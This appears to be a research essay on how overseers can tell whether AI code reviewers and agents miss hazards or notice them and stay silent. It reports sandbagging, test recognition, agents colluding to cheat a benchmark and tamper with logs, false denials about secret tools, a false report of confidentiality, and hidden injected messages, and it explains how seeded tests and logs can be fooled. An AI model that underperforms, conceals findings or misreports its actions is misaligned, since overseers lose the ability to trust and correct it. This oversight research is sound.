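Much careless reviewing isn't meant to avoid findings. A reviewer that skims everything may simply have learned in training that fast reviews are rewarded. A reviewer is more suspicious if it reads changes to the shop's fonts line by line but skims payment code, where a finding could hold up a release for days. It can avoid findings this way without detecting a hazard in any particular file, as long as it can tell which kinds of file often contain them. Selective skimming also makes its coverage look better than it is. If it reads 90% of the files but the other 10% contain half the hazards, it will notice at most half of the hazards.

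The engineer can't separate the two problems by counting silences. Suppose one reviewer notices half of the dangerous changes and reports every one it notices (d = 0.5, h = 1), while another notices them all and reports half (d = 1, h = 0.5). Both flag 50% of dangerous changes. For payment code, with a starting risk of 10% and a false alarm rate of 5%, silence from either reviewer lowers her estimate of the risk to 5.5%.

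The remedies differ, though, and fixing one problem can cause the other. Suppose the company starts penalising its reviewer whenever the log shows that it noticed a hazard and kept quiet. The reviewer stops concealing hazards, so its reporting rate rises from 60% to 100%, but it also starts looking less, and its detection rate falls from 90% to 50%. The flag rate therefore drops from 54% to 50%, which leaves the company slightly worse off.

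### When a duty to disclose discourages testing

Economists have found a similar danger in laws that make sellers reveal what they know. In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) reached the conclusion, which they called paradoxical, that a seller will test its product and disclose the result unless disclosure is mandatory.

For example, suppose the agent that wrote the refund change can now choose whether to run the attacks that produce the safety score from 0 to 1. Its goal is to make the engineer's estimate high, and it can't prove that it never ran the attacks.

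If reporting is voluntary, a sceptical engineer assumes that an agent with no score to show ran the attack tests and hid a terrible result. The engineer therefore gives an agent that skips the tests an estimate of 0, while an agent that runs them and shows its score gets 0.5 on average. The agent is better off testing as long as the burden of testing is less than 0.5 on the same scale.

Now suppose the agent must attach any score it has, and always obeys. A missing score can only mean that it didn't run the tests, so the engineer has no reason to change her starting estimate of 0.5. Testing would also bring the agent 0.5 on average, minus the effort of running the tests. If testing takes any effort at all, the agent does better by not testing, so the engineer sees no results under this rule.

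Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, studied a less extreme case, in which the cost of testing varies between firms and buyers can't tell an ignorant firm from a secretive one. Firms again learn more when they are allowed to keep silent, both because they can hide a bad result and because buyers are suspicious of silence, which makes it costly to have no result to show. In the refund example, the agent's gain from testing depends heavily on that suspicion.

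| Reporting rule | How often the engineer expects the agent to test | Her estimate if no score is attached | Agent's average gain from testing, before costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | Any | 0.50 | 0 |
| Voluntary | Never | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Voluntary | Half the time | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Voluntary | 90% of the time | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Voluntary | Always | 0 | 0.50 |

If testing lowers the agent's payoff by 0.3, the agent will test when the engineer expects it always to test, but not when she expects it never to test. An engineer who doesn't react to missing scores may end up with an agent that has no scores.

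Polinsky and Shavell found that society could be better off under either voluntary or mandatory disclosure. Voluntary disclosure leads to more tests, but the extra results that buyers see are the favourable ones. That is a poor trade-off for an overseer who is mainly worried about bad results. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concluded that mandatory disclosure is socially desirable for sellers, whereas buyers may need the freedom to keep silent before they will gather useful information. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* finds that a duty to disclose no longer gives the best outcome if owners know more than buyers even before they investigate. An agent reviewing its own code could likewise know more than its overseer before the review starts.

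The economists' argument applies to an AI only if the AI decides whether to investigate, as the seller does in their models. If the company's own system runs all ten checks on every change, the agent doesn't make that decision, and a duty to report the results can't discourage checking. Polinsky and Shavell note that mandatory disclosure would clearly be desirable if the government could perfectly regulate how much firms investigate.

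They also assume that buyers can't see whether a firm has investigated, although the state, which can compel testimony, sometimes can. A company that runs an AI on its own machines is closer to the state's position. It can check whether the reviewer opened the refund file, but will find it harder to check how carefully the reviewer read it.

Voluntary disclosure also encourages a seller to test only if the test might produce good news that the seller can prove. A reviewer that can only raise warnings, and wants the change to go live, has nothing to gain by looking for problems. We can use the economics to identify which rules would reward not looking, but not to tell whether any particular model has learned not to look.

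Polinsky and Shavell also considered firms that must pay for all the harm their products cause, whether or not they knew of the risk. Buyers are then compensated either way, so the disclosure rule makes no difference, and firms have a reason to find out about risks. The company could apply the same idea by marking the reviewer down for every hazard that later turns up in code it passed, whether or not it had noticed it. Not looking would then offer no protection, except for hazards that never come to light.

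### Learning only just enough

A sender that does investigate may stop as soon as it has enough to make its case. In Escudé's model of covert learning, the sender and the receiver start equally uninformed. The sender can investigate in secret, as thoroughly as it likes, without giving anything up. It may be able to prove what it concluded, but it can't prove how it investigated. If it can prove news better than the receiver's starting estimate, it learns only enough to send its message.

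One of Escudé's worked examples is easy to adapt to the online shop. A change has a one-in-three chance of being safe. The agent can attach a badge if its tests put that chance at 50% or more, and it can always say "I don't know". The engineer rejects the change if she thinks the chance is below 40%. She releases it to a few customers if she thinks the chance is between 40% and 80%, and to everyone if it is 80% or more. The agent values a limited release at 1 and a full release at 3.

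The agent would like to commit publicly to tests demanding enough that a badge would mean an 80% chance that a change is safe. Five in 12 changes would then earn the badge and get a full release, for an average payoff of 1.25. But the engineer can't see which tests the agent ran. If she took the badge to mean an 80% chance, the agent could quietly switch to weaker tests that gave two-thirds of changes a badge but left the chance of safety at 50%. She foresees this and takes the badge to mean only a 50% chance. The agent then runs those weaker tests and gets a limited release two-thirds of the time, for an average payoff of 0.67.

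In this outcome, the engineer learns everything the agent learned, and she correctly takes "I don't know" to mean that the agent's tests showed the change to be unsafe. Her problem is that she can learn so little from the badge, and the secrecy also harms the agent.

Escudé shows that the receiver does best if the sender can prove only complete certainty, because the sender then has to investigate fully to gain anything. *Test Design* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) similarly finds that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers choose the information, and that a planner could improve the outcome by raising the pass mark. However, software tests seldom deliver certainty, and they take time and computation, so too high a standard could discourage the agent from testing at all. The result also depends on secrecy, which a company could reduce by requiring a record of the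 search.

### Evidence that models can hold back

In 2024, van der Weij and colleagues showed that leading models could, when instructed, do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities while keeping up their general performance. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) also cites 2024 work by Meinke and colleagues, who found that some leading models spontaneously showed scheming behaviours, including strategic underperformance.

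Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, summarise a later experiment that measured how well models can control their scores. The researchers recorded each model's normal result on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and then told it to aim for a particular level of accuracy. Models that were better at reasoning and following instructions, both qualities the engineer wants in a reviewer, were more susceptible to this kind of sandbagging.

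Experiments that instruct a model to do badly show that it can, but not that it tends to. There is less evidence of models deliberately underperforming without being told to. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report treats this as a possibility. A model might choose to do worse on a test of dangerous capabilities to improve its chances of deployment or to reduce the monitoring it faces. All of this work concerns models whose own abilities are being tested. Applying it to a reviewer that reads other people's code less carefully to avoid finding anything requires a further assumption, though the skill involved seems much the same.

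Detecting sandbagging from answers alone is difficult. *Below-Chance Blindness* borrows a method psychologists use to examine people suspected of faking memory loss. Someone who can't remember should get about 50 out of 100 two-option questions right by guessing. Someone who gets only 30 right almost certainly knows many of the answers and is avoiding them. But when researchers told small models to underperform, the models favoured particular answer positions instead of scoring well below chance.

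*Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) considers whether such habits could reveal sandbagging. It warns that a sufficiently sophisticated model could imitate both a normal level of accuracy and a normal spread of answers.

A reviewer would do the equivalent of scoring below chance if it flagged dangerous changes less often than harmless ones. A concealing reviewer might do that, because it has identified which changes to avoid mentioning. A reviewer that doesn't look can't tell which changes are dangerous, so it would comment on both kinds about equally often, and the psychologists' test would not detect it.

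Asking the model directly isn't reliable either. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked several models 11 yes/no questions about sandbagging. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrongly answered yes to three of them and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrongly answered yes to six, while three other ordinary models made no false confessions. An engineer who replaced every reviewer that confessed would sometimes replace one that hadn't sandbagged.

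### Planting hazards to measure the flag rate

A more direct approach is for the overseer to plant known problems, called seeded hazards, and count how many the reviewer flags. Airports do this with threat-image projection, in which software adds a picture of a gun or a bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag. After the screener raises the alarm or misses the threat, they learn that the picture was artificial. Supervisors can therefore measure how often screeners notice threats during ordinary shifts, when real threats are far too rare to measure this.

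Software engineers have used error seeding since the 1970s, partly to estimate how many real faults remain. Suppose the company plants 20 faults in the shop's code, and the reviewer finds 15 of them along with nine real ones. If real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, the reviewer has found about 75% of the real ones too, so there were about 12 and about three remain. But people tend to plant the kinds of fault they can think of, so real ones may well be harder to find.

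The share of seeded hazards that the reviewer flags is an estimate of dh. A hazard counts as missed whether the reviewer overlooked it, never opened the file, or saw it and kept quiet, so the engineer can use the estimate in the formula without knowing why a hazard went unflagged.

Even if the reviewer flags all of 50 seeded hazards, it may still miss others. If its true miss rate were m, the chance of a perfect score would be (1 − m)^50, which falls to 5% when m is about 6%, so the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is about 6%. With one miss in 50, the bound rises to about 9%. To bring it below 1%, the engineer would need the reviewer to flag 299 seeded hazards without a miss.

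A miss rate of 6% would be good enough for most purposes. In payment code, the remaining risk when the AI raises no warning would be only 0.7%. But the 6% bound applies only to hazards like those she planted. If only five of the 50 were severe, catching all five is consistent with a miss rate of up to 45% for severe hazards.

She can test whether the reviewer is looking less carefully than it could by giving a fresh copy the same changes and computing time, and explicitly telling it to find a security hole. If the copy finds 95% of the seeded holes and the reviewer flags 50% in ordinary reviews, lack of ability can't explain the difference. The reviewer may have looked less hard or kept quiet about what it found, and its log may help her tell which. It may also have had an innocent reason for looking less hard for security holes, since it had to check for other kinds of problems that the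 copy could ignore.

### When the reviewer recognises the test

Seeded hazards give the right answer only if the reviewer treats them like real ones. Evaluation awareness, meaning a model's recognition that people are testing it, can break that link. Suppose the reviewer recognises 60% of the seeded hazards as tests and flags all of those, but flags only half of the rest. Its score is

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8

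If the AI never mistakes a real hazard for a test, it flags 50% of hazards in real work. The engineer enters 80% in the formula and concludes that the risk after silence is 2.3%, when it is actually 5.5%.

The error grows as the reviewer gets better at spotting tests. If it recognises 80% of them, it scores 90%, and her estimate falls to 1.2%. That is below the 2% at which she would read the code herself, so she lets through changes she ought to read. At 95% recognition, the reviewer has a 28% chance of a perfect score on 50 seeded hazards, even though it still misses half of the real ones.

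She might try to correct for this by discarding every seeded hazard that the reviewer called a test in its written reasoning. But the reviewer may recognise tests without mentioning them. If it mentions only half the tests it recognises, she discards 30 of the 100 seeded hazards. It flagged 50 of the remaining 70, so she estimates a flag rate of 71%, still well above the true 50%.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) treats voiced awareness as a lower bound on actual awareness, because models may not reveal what they recognise and companies often show outsiders only part of a model's reasoning. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out a different weakness in asking afterwards: a model that correctly says "yes, that was a test" may have worked it out only when asked.

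### How well current models recognise tests

Models are fairly good at telling tests from real use when someone asks them to. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models transcripts of both kinds and measured how often each model rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would score 50%. The models scored between 76% (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) and 89% (Claude Opus 4.6). In each of the three commercial model families, the newest model did best. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, June 2026) reported that Neo Research had found the same ability in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

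These figures show only what models can recognise. The evidence on whether they act on it is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites Sheshadri and colleagues (2025), who found a "compliance gap" of more than 1% between settings in only five of 25 models, and Knecht and colleagues (2026), who found that voiced awareness had limited effect on behaviour. However, when Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activations to suppress voiced awareness, the model in some cases became more likely to misbehave when it had a staged opportunity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model voiced awareness so often.

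Some newer models may react more strongly to being told that a task is part of a benchmark. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) describes a task that tempts models to cheat. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced cheating by Anthropic's Fable 5.2 from 34% of runs to 7%, but reduced cheating by its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

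Anthropic's own figures are consistent with this but don't settle it. An investigator examines the model's internal state, and a judge model then scores each audit transcript. The scores indicated that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change in the model's behaviour. An overseer needs to know both to correct a test score.

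On November 3, 2026, OpenAI researchers published a comparison of how six models behaved on a safety test called "Respecting warnings" and in similar situations from real use of Codex. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that, perhaps surprisingly, all six did worse on the test than in real use, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. The models voiced awareness of being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, against 4.6% to 23.5% in real use.

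According to the researchers, the models' success depended on how they interpreted the test. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they mistook it for a test of resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, presumably because they took the genuine warnings for a trick. The researchers caution that they could match tests to real cases only approximately.

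A seeded hazard could mislead the engineer in the same way. If the reviewer thinks the planted hole is a test of whether it will follow its instruction to comment only on style, it may not flag the hole. Suppose it recognises 60% of the planted holes as tests and flags 20% of those, but flags half of the rest. It would score 32%, and the engineer would underrate a reviewer that flags 50% of holes in real work.

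More realistic tests should reduce both errors. Anthropic now builds some scenarios from real internal transcripts, according to Business Standard. But OpenAI warns that models can notice inconsistencies in simulated tools even when the conversation is real, and that a setting that convinced one generation of models may not convince the next. The engineer has an advantage because she can plant hazards in the ordinary review queue, as airports do with bags, and remove them before release. She could reuse mistakes her own programmers made. She should be wary of training the reviewer on the planted hazards it missed, since it might learn to recognize planted hazards instead of real ones.

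The reviewer's suspicion that it is being tested doesn't distort its score if it is equally suspicious in real work. Suppose it flags every hazard it takes for a test and half of the rest. If it takes 60% of test hazards for tests, it flags 80% of them. That score is accurate if it also takes 60% of real hazards for tests, but if it takes only 10% of real hazards for tests, it flags 55% of them.

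## Whether AI agents report what they notice

The engineer can measure how often her reviewer flags seeded hazards, but a low rate doesn't show whether it misses them or notices them and keeps quiet. To measure the reporting rate separately, researchers need a sign that an agent noticed a problem, such as a line in its written reasoning or private notes, and a record of whether it then told anyone. Several experiments from 2026 have both. In some of them, agents notice a problem nearly every time and refuse to take part in it, but almost never tell a human.

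### A reporting rate that fell during training

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work as a small organisation. One copy acts as chief executive and hires up to eight others as specialists, and they coordinate on a message board. The researchers used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score, and gave all the agents in an organisation the same score. They saved the model at ten points between steps 50 and 200 of training and ran each saved version through three scenarios, 30 times each.

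In the takeover scenario, the agents can revoke a human committee's control, and they can also report concerns to an independent inspector-general. In the whistleblowing scenario, engineers must decide whether to sign a doctored safety report on a product that could catch fire, and they can inform a regulator. In the cyberattack scenario, the agents are urged by other agents to join an attack on a model-hosting service to get credit for a test that nobody can solve, and they can alert the team that runs the test.

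Throughout training, no agent revoked the committee's control or joined the attack, and at least 99% of the engineers refused to sign. But how often the agents told a human changed a great deal.

| Training step | Takeover: runs with a report to the inspector-general or committee | Whistleblowing: engineers who told the regulator | Cyberattack: runs with a report to the test team |
|---|---|---|---|
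| 50 | 100% | 68% | 77% |
| 165–170 | 7% or less | 36–38% | 3% or less |
| 180 | 7% or less | 45% | 3% or less |
| 190 | 7% or less | 68% | 0% |
| 200 | 7% or less | 53% | 0% |

By step 100, reports had collapsed in the takeover scenario and fallen to 20% in the cyberattack scenario, and neither recovered. Reports to the regulator fell by almost half, returned to their starting level, and then slipped again at the end of training. The overall change in that scenario was not statistically significant.

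The cyberattack scenario separates noticing from reporting most clearly. Up to step 180, at least one agent considered alerting the test team in 97–100% of runs, so the agents knew there was something to report and whom to tell. The flag rate fell from 77% to 3% or less almost entirely because agents became less likely to report what they noticed. Suppose an overseer puts the risk of such an attack at 10% and expects no false alarms. With a flag rate of 77%, silence lowers her estimate to 2.5%, but with a flag rate of 3% it lowers it only to 9.7%. If she still relied on the rate she measured at step 50, she would underestimate the risk by a factor of about four.

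By step 200, an agent considered alerting the team in only 70% of runs. If that share kept falling, an overseer who searched the agents' reasoning for unreported problems would also find fewer signs of them.

With 30 runs per checkpoint, a result of no reports is still consistent with a true reporting rate of almost 10%. From step 186, a different version of the model played the agents urging the attack, so the last results aren't fully comparable with the earlier ones. The takeover results are also harder to interpret than the others because no agent took control, which makes it less obvious that the missing reports left anyone unaware of a hazard.

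### Warnings that stay inside the group

The agents remained critical of one another. During training, the share of jobs in which one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67%. Agents also used the shared message board to object to wrongdoing. At step 170, one agent in the cyberattack scenario listed the ways the plan broke the rules and added, "I will not be taking part." Anyone reading the board would have learned about the plan, but the test team received no report.

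Zarov and colleagues call this pattern insularity. They attribute it to training that never rewarded the agents for reporting to anyone outside the group, so the agents came to favour actions within it. They acknowledge that their experiments don't isolate this cause.

It is reasonable to guess that reporting fades because nothing rewards it, but the whistleblowing results don't fit a simple version of that explanation. Reports to the regulator should have kept falling too, and instead they recovered. The mix of tasks changed during training, which may have pushed reporting in different directions at different times. The researchers also lacked the computing power to train a single agent on the same tasks for comparison, so nobody can say whether the shared score mattered or whether any reinforcement learning on these tasks would have had the same effect. They plan to test the explanation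 much more directly by rewarding outside reports.

Agents may also stay silent because each leaves the report to somebody else. Zarov and colleagues mention research on human bystanders, who are less likely to help when others are present. Their own experiments include a case that looks similar, in a game where two crew members must leave so that the rest have enough air. In two of the 30 runs at step 200, the crew drew lots, most of those chosen declined to go, and nobody volunteered in their place. The air ran out with six or seven still aboard.

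If reports disappear because reviewers wait for one another, adding reviewers would help the engineer less than she might hope. Eight reviewers that each independently report 30% of the hazards they all notice would together leave only about 6% unreported, but nearly all could go unreported if the reviewers instead wait for one another.

Single agents also report less in some conditions, so groups can't be the whole explanation. *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) examines when an agent reports misconduct to outsiders. According to Zarov and colleagues, it found less whistleblowing when the task was more complex and when the agent had more alternatives to reporting. A reviewer in the online shop has a complicated job and many other things it could do next. A simple test with one planted hole and little else to do could therefore overstate how often the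 reviewer reports problems in ordinary work.

### What changes when the user asks

Whistleblowing is an unusually demanding report because the agent has to bypass the people it works for. Most overseers only want an AI to tell its own user what it found. *When AI Finds Hidden Messages, Does It Report?* (Guey, Jahangir and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models did this in 1,280 simulated sessions.

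The user asks an assistant to look something up, such as whether a reservation is still active. In most sessions, the page with the answer also contains a message addressed to a different AI. Some of these messages are harmless. Others ask for something the user would object to, such as cancelling the reservation and concealing the change. The assistant is not assigned to be a monitor, and the message does not involve it. In half of the sessions, the user adds one sentence asking to be told about any messages addressed to other AI agents.

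The results are clearest when the message is harmful and in plain text, because the assistant then has little difficulty reading it. Each count in the table is out of 32 sessions.

| Model | Mentioned any message, without being asked | Said that a message was for another AI, when asked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29 | 32 |
| Qwen 3.5-122B-A10B | 6 | 31 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 1 | 32 |

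With the request, the number of users who heard about the message rose from 36 out of 128 to at least 127 across the four models. If an overseer initially put the risk at 10%, silence would have lowered that estimate to 7.4% without the request and to about 0.1% with it. The second figure accounts for false alarms, which occurred in 11 of the study's 128 sessions with no message.

The request may also have made the models look harder, so the rise doesn't measure reporting alone. But even without the request, the models had clearly read at least part of the plain-text messages. The task required a reference code that appeared only in the message, and the models found it in 511 of 512 plain-text sessions.

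Guey and colleagues also looked for direct proof that a model had understood a message and not mentioned it. They found 11 plain-text cases in which the model's private notes showed that it understood the message, but it did not mention the message to the user. In one case, Gemini wrote in its notes that the message asked another AI to publish the name of a private file, and that it "will not comply". It then answered the user's original question correctly without mentioning the attempted interference.

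The count of eleven cases depends heavily on what the models wrote down. In a smaller set of sessions, the researchers asked the models to note who each message was for and what it requested. For harmful plain-text messages without a request to report, the number of sessions with notes showing that the model understood rose from 3 to 26 out of 32. The number in which the model understood and told the user nothing rose from 3 to 18. The models told slightly more users than before, so this rise doesn't mean they had become more secretive. Writing fuller notes may have drawn their attention to the message, but the notes also revealed silences that ordinary notes would not have shown. An engineer who estimates her reviewer's reporting rate from its log has the same problem. If the log is sparse, she can't tell whether a silent reviewer noticed a hazard.

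Researchers can also judge what a model said to its user more reliably than what it understood. Guey and colleagues used automatic rules to judge both, and AI readers checked 175 sessions. The readers agreed with the rules about whether the model had told the user in 171 sessions, but about whether it had already understood the message in only 156.

The request's effect varied far more between models when the researchers disguised the text of the message. GPT-5.6 Sol again went from telling no users to telling all of them. Qwen went from none to only 8 out of 32 for harmful messages, probably in part because it often couldn't read them. The provider's filter blocked most of Claude's sessions with disguised messages, so the study provides little evidence of what Claude would have done. On average, the request increased the notification rate for harmful disguised messages by 54.7 percentage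 points, but the true increase could be anywhere from 36.7 to 78.1 points, depending on what would have happened in the failed sessions.

Silence usually accompanied good behaviour here too. The models carried out the harmful request in only 6 of 512 sessions, and never when the user had asked for reports. Once, however, Qwen published the private filename without warning the user, then falsely told them, "Private draft filename kept confidential as requested."

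### Asking an agent what it has done

An agent reporting on its own conduct can usually see its earlier decision, so a wrong answer is unlikely to come from a failure to notice what it did. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) used this to test whether models admit to something they have done.

The models played Liar's Bar, a card game based on bluffing. Before play, each could accept a secret tool, either a private channel to one other player or private hints on strategy. The researchers took 114 cases in which one of four recent models had accepted a neutrally described tool, and asked the model whether it had accepted. In half the continuations, they told it that an observer could check the record of its decision, and in the other half that the observer would see only its public report. They also varied whether the model would lose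 ten points if the observer found that it had accepted.

The models falsely denied accepting the tool in 72 of 456 continuations, and in 65 of those they had also chosen to keep it.

| Model | False denials when the observer can check | False denials when the observer sees only the report |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 60 | 9 of 60 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 of 60 | 13 of 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 of 48 | 48 of 48 |
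| Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

The same question produced very different answers depending on whether the reply could be checked. An engineer who asks her AI reviewer whether it skipped the refund file should trust a "no" more if the reviewer has been told that she can look at the log. She also can't apply one model's record to another, even when both come from the same company, because Sonnet 5 denied the truth every time its reply couldn't be checked, while Opus 5 never did.

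The evidence is mixed on whether the models were hiding something they knew to be unfair. Zeng and Rudzicz also offered fair tools that were open to every player. Sonnet 5 often denied accepting those as well, although there was nothing unfair to conceal. GPT-5.5 denied only the secret tools, which looks more like deliberate concealment. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same, but it had accepted only three fair offers, too few to show that it was being selective.

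Adding the penalty reduced GPT-5.5's false denials about the private channel from 7 of 15 to 2 of 15, although the model now had more to lose by admitting the truth. This is also not what one would expect from a calculating sender. Since the exchange took place around a bluffing game, a model may have treated a false public report as part of the game. Zeng and Rudzicz say their test measures what models report and doesn't establish hidden intent.

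### No alarm from 1,200 agents

There is much less evidence from real incidents, where nobody has set things up to distinguish noticing from reporting. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the most striking case because it involved so many agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is by two staff members from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI trying to work out for themselves what the agents had done.

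According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used an unauthorised message board. Within four hours, they had developed a way to cheat on every task in the test, ExploitGym. They then worked together for days to get the scoring system to accept the cheats, and they tried to tamper with logs. The attempted tampering matters to any overseer who plans to use a log to find out what an agent noticed.

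Zarov and colleagues, citing the reports by METR and OpenAI, say that none of the agents alerted a human. At least one agent reportedly decided that another agent's actions towards Hugging Face were malicious and refused to take part, so the lack of a warning doesn't show that every agent approved. An agent could also have raised an objection somewhere that no person was reading.

With so many agents, even a very low reporting rate should have produced some warnings. Suppose all 1,200 had noticed the attack, had a way to reach a person, and decided independently whether to use it. At a reporting rate of 1%, about 12 would have sent a warning, and the chance of no warnings would have been less than one in 100,000. So either at least one of those assumptions is wrong or the reporting rate was well below 1%. Independence is the most doubtful assumption, because the agents were reading one another's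 messages. An agent in an isolated test environment may also have had no obvious way to contact a person.

### Whether models reveal only what helps them

Disclosure theory assumes that a sender works out which information it would benefit from revealing. If language models don't do this, an engineer can't interpret their silence as a buyer interprets a seller's. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) tested eight models as senders in Crawford and Sobel's (1982) cheap-talk game, using 39,569 model calls.

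A sender sees a number ω between 0 and 1 and sends a message to a receiver, who then guesses ω. The receiver wants the guess to equal ω, while the sender wants it to equal ω + b, where b is the sender's bias. The sender therefore has a reason to exaggerate, and a sensible receiver discounts what it hears. Crawford and Sobel showed that the sender can then credibly report only which broad interval ω falls in, with each interval 4b longer than the one below it.

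With a bias of 0.12, for example, there are at most two intervals, from 0 to 0.26 and from 0.26 to 1. The receiver guesses the middle of whichever interval the sender names, so 0.13 or 0.63. A sender whose number is exactly 0.26 wants a guess of 0.38, which is equally far from both. Every other sender prefers to name the interval that contains their number, so no sender gains by lying.

The table compares the theory with what the models did. Informativeness runs from 0, when the message reveals nothing about the number, to 1, when it reveals the number exactly.

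| Sender's bias (b) | Most intervals possible in theory | Informativeness in theory | Informativeness of the models' messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models revealed far more than the theory predicts, because they didn't use intervals at all. They simply added their bias to the number. A model that saw 0.50 and had a bias of 0.12 would typically report 0.62, and a receiver who had learned the habit could subtract 0.12 and recover the truth. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference compared with telling them to be honest. (The averages leave out one model, Llama-3.3-70B, which too often replied in the wrong format.)

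The four reasoning models could at least partly produce the theoretical strategy. When the researchers told them how many intervals to use, Gemini 3.5 Flash named a correct interval in 84–99% of its messages and GPT-5.5 in 65–80%. None of them adopted the strategy without that hint.

Vagueness gave the models no advantage in this experiment, so the results don't show whether they would stay honest if it did, as Hasani Balyani and colleagues accept. The receiver was a statistical program that had already learned how each sender's messages related to the true numbers. Against such a receiver, a sender with a bias of 0.12 loses 0.0144 on average by revealing everything and about 0.050 by using the two intervals.

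In *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?*, Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu (2025) had models play The Chameleon, a party game in which every player except one, the chameleon, knows a secret word. Each player gives a one-word clue, and then they vote on who the chameleon is. If they pick correctly, the chameleon can still win by guessing the secret word, so the others need clues vague enough not to give the word away.

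The models' clues revealed too much. In games with four players and 16 possible words, a team of GPT-5 players identified a GPT-5 chameleon 64% of the time but never won, because the chameleon worked out the secret word. The team would have won 23% of games by ignoring the secret and voting for the first player every time. Telling the models to be more secretive barely helped, though Karabag and colleagues could make them more secretive by altering their internal activations.

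Both games suggest that models are poor at revealing just the right amount of information. They are less reassuring about silence, because the sender in each game must say something every turn. A reviewer in the online shop can post nothing. That takes no skill, and neither did Sonnet 5's flat "no" about its secret tool. A model could therefore reveal too much whenever it describes its work and still not mention the hole in the refund code.

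The kind of distortion also matters. If a reviewer exaggerates every risk by the same amount, the engineer can learn to subtract that amount, as the receiver did. She can't correct an empty comment box this way, because it contains no number to adjust.

### Concealment, habit, instructions or a missing channel

An agent that noticed a hazard and didn't report it may have been concealing it. It may also have been following a habit from training, interpreting its instructions narrowly, or working without any way to reach a person. Each explanation predicts a different response from the agent when the overseer changes something.

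| Reason for the silence | If the overseer asks for reports | If the hazard becomes more serious | If the overseer can check the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No working channel | No effect until someone fixes the channel | Little effect | Little effect |
| Narrow reading of instructions | Many more reports | Same or more reports | Little effect |
| Habit from training | Possibly more reports | Little effect | Little effect |
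| Strategic concealment | Evasion or false denials | Fewer reports | More honest answers |

Narrow reading of instructions explains the hidden-message results best. GPT-5.6 Sol told none of its users about harmful plain-text messages until they asked, and then it told all of them. A model that wanted to keep the messages secret would have had little reason to give them up so easily. (It might have done so if the request made it suspect a test, but then it should arguably have been suspicious of an odd message in the first place.)

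The models in that study also mentioned harmful messages more often than harmless ones, which is evidence against concealment. If they were omitting findings strategically, they should have left out the most serious ones most often. Without being asked, they mentioned 36 of the 128 harmful plain-text messages but only 3 of the 128 harmless ones. The comparison is limited because Claude accounts for 29 of the 36, and knowing about a cancelled reservation is very different from knowing something that would affect people's control over AI systems.

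Something in Avalon-M1's training very probably caused the fall in reporting. The agents had somewhere to report in every scenario and used it at step 50, and the scenarios stayed almost the same afterwards while the model changed. Instructions or a missing channel therefore can't easily explain the fall. The most natural explanation seems to be a habit of dealing with problems inside the group, though nobody has shown which part of the training produced it. For the Hugging Face attack, a missing channel is still a possible explanation.

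The secret-tool experiment contains the best evidence of concealment, since nearly all the false denials came when the observer couldn't check. OpenAI's agent on October 6 also denied removing its monitor when the user asked. If the engineer's reviewer behaved like that, it would respond to her request for reports with a false answer instead of a warning. But the experiment involved a bluffing game, and OpenAI hasn't been able to explain its agent's behaviour, so neither case shows how common concealment is in ordinary work.

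When a reviewer doing routine checks stays silent, narrow instructions and habit therefore seem more likely causes than concealment. The engineer could start by adding a sentence to the instructions that asks the reviewer to report every hazard it notices, including those outside the task. This takes almost no effort, and she can test whether it worked by planting the same hazards before and after adding it.

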